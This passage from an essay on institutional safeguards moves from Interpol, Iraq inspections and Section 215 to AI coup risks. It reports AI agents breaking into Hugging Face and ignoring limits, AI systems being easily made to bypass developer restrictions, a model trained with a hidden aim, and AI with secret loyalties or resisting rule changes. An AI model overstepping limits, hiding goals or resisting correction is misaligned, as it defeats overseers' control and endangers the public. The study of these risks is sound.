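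Narrow mandates have a mixed record. Interpol, which passes arrest requests between the world's police forces, has a constitution that forbids it to intervene in political cases. Its policy also barred notices against refugees at the request of the country they had fled. In November 2018, Thai police nevertheless arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer who was a refugee in Australia, on an Interpol notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol's rules helped to get the notice withdrawn within days, but Thailand still held him for more than two months.

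A mandate can also be too narrow to stop the danger. Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors in Iraq visited only the sites the government declared, and they missed a secret weapons programme. Their agency responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Governments adopted that change openly and could decline it, whereas the public did not know about the wider reading of Section 215 and so could not object.

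Congress also set the power in Section 215 to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed it several times. During the 2010 and 2011 renewals, the public and many lawmakers did not know how the government was using the power. By the next deadline, in 2015, they knew, and Congress renewed the power in a law that also banned the bulk collection. The remaining power lapsed in 2020 when Congress did not renew it again. This is only one case, but it suggests that an expiry date is of little use if the government can hide how it uses the power.

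The AI treaty has no expiry date, because its drafters want the halt to last until the danger has passed. A fixed end date would let a patient cheat prepare to build superintelligence as soon as the rules expired. A coalition could reduce this problem by setting expiry dates only for particular powers, such as tracking researchers, and leaving the limits on training in force.

AI systems that refuse unlawful orders could act as a check on coups, as reluctant soldiers have in the past. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build in such refusals, test systems for secret loyalties, and share the best AI with several independent groups. There is little evidence that this would work. Scher and colleagues noted in late 2025 that it was fairly easy to get AI systems to do things their developers had tried to prevent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ignored limits without being ordered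 to, so refusals that developers train into a system may also fail.

Testing for secret loyalties has had some success. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed because it could use the model but could not examine its inner workings or training data. An outside inspector would therefore need the access that companies are least willing to give. The experiment did not test a model whose makers were determined to hide the aim from experts.

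Davidson and colleagues also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, but this is safer only if the suppliers' systems can stop each other. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of having built in a secret loyalty. If a coup needs the cooperation of all three suppliers' systems, the chance that all three are disloyal is one in 8,000. But if any one supplier's systems could carry out a coup alone, having three suppliers instead of one raises the chance that at least one is disloyal from 5% to 14%.

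An AI's refusal to obey unlawful orders also depends on who decides what is lawful. A leader who controls the courts can make an order legal, and one who controls the developer can have the AI retrained until it obeys. Developers could require several people from different institutions to approve any change to the AI's rules, so that no leader could retrain it alone. But an AI that resisted every change to its rules would be dangerous if the rules were wrong or it had misunderstood them.
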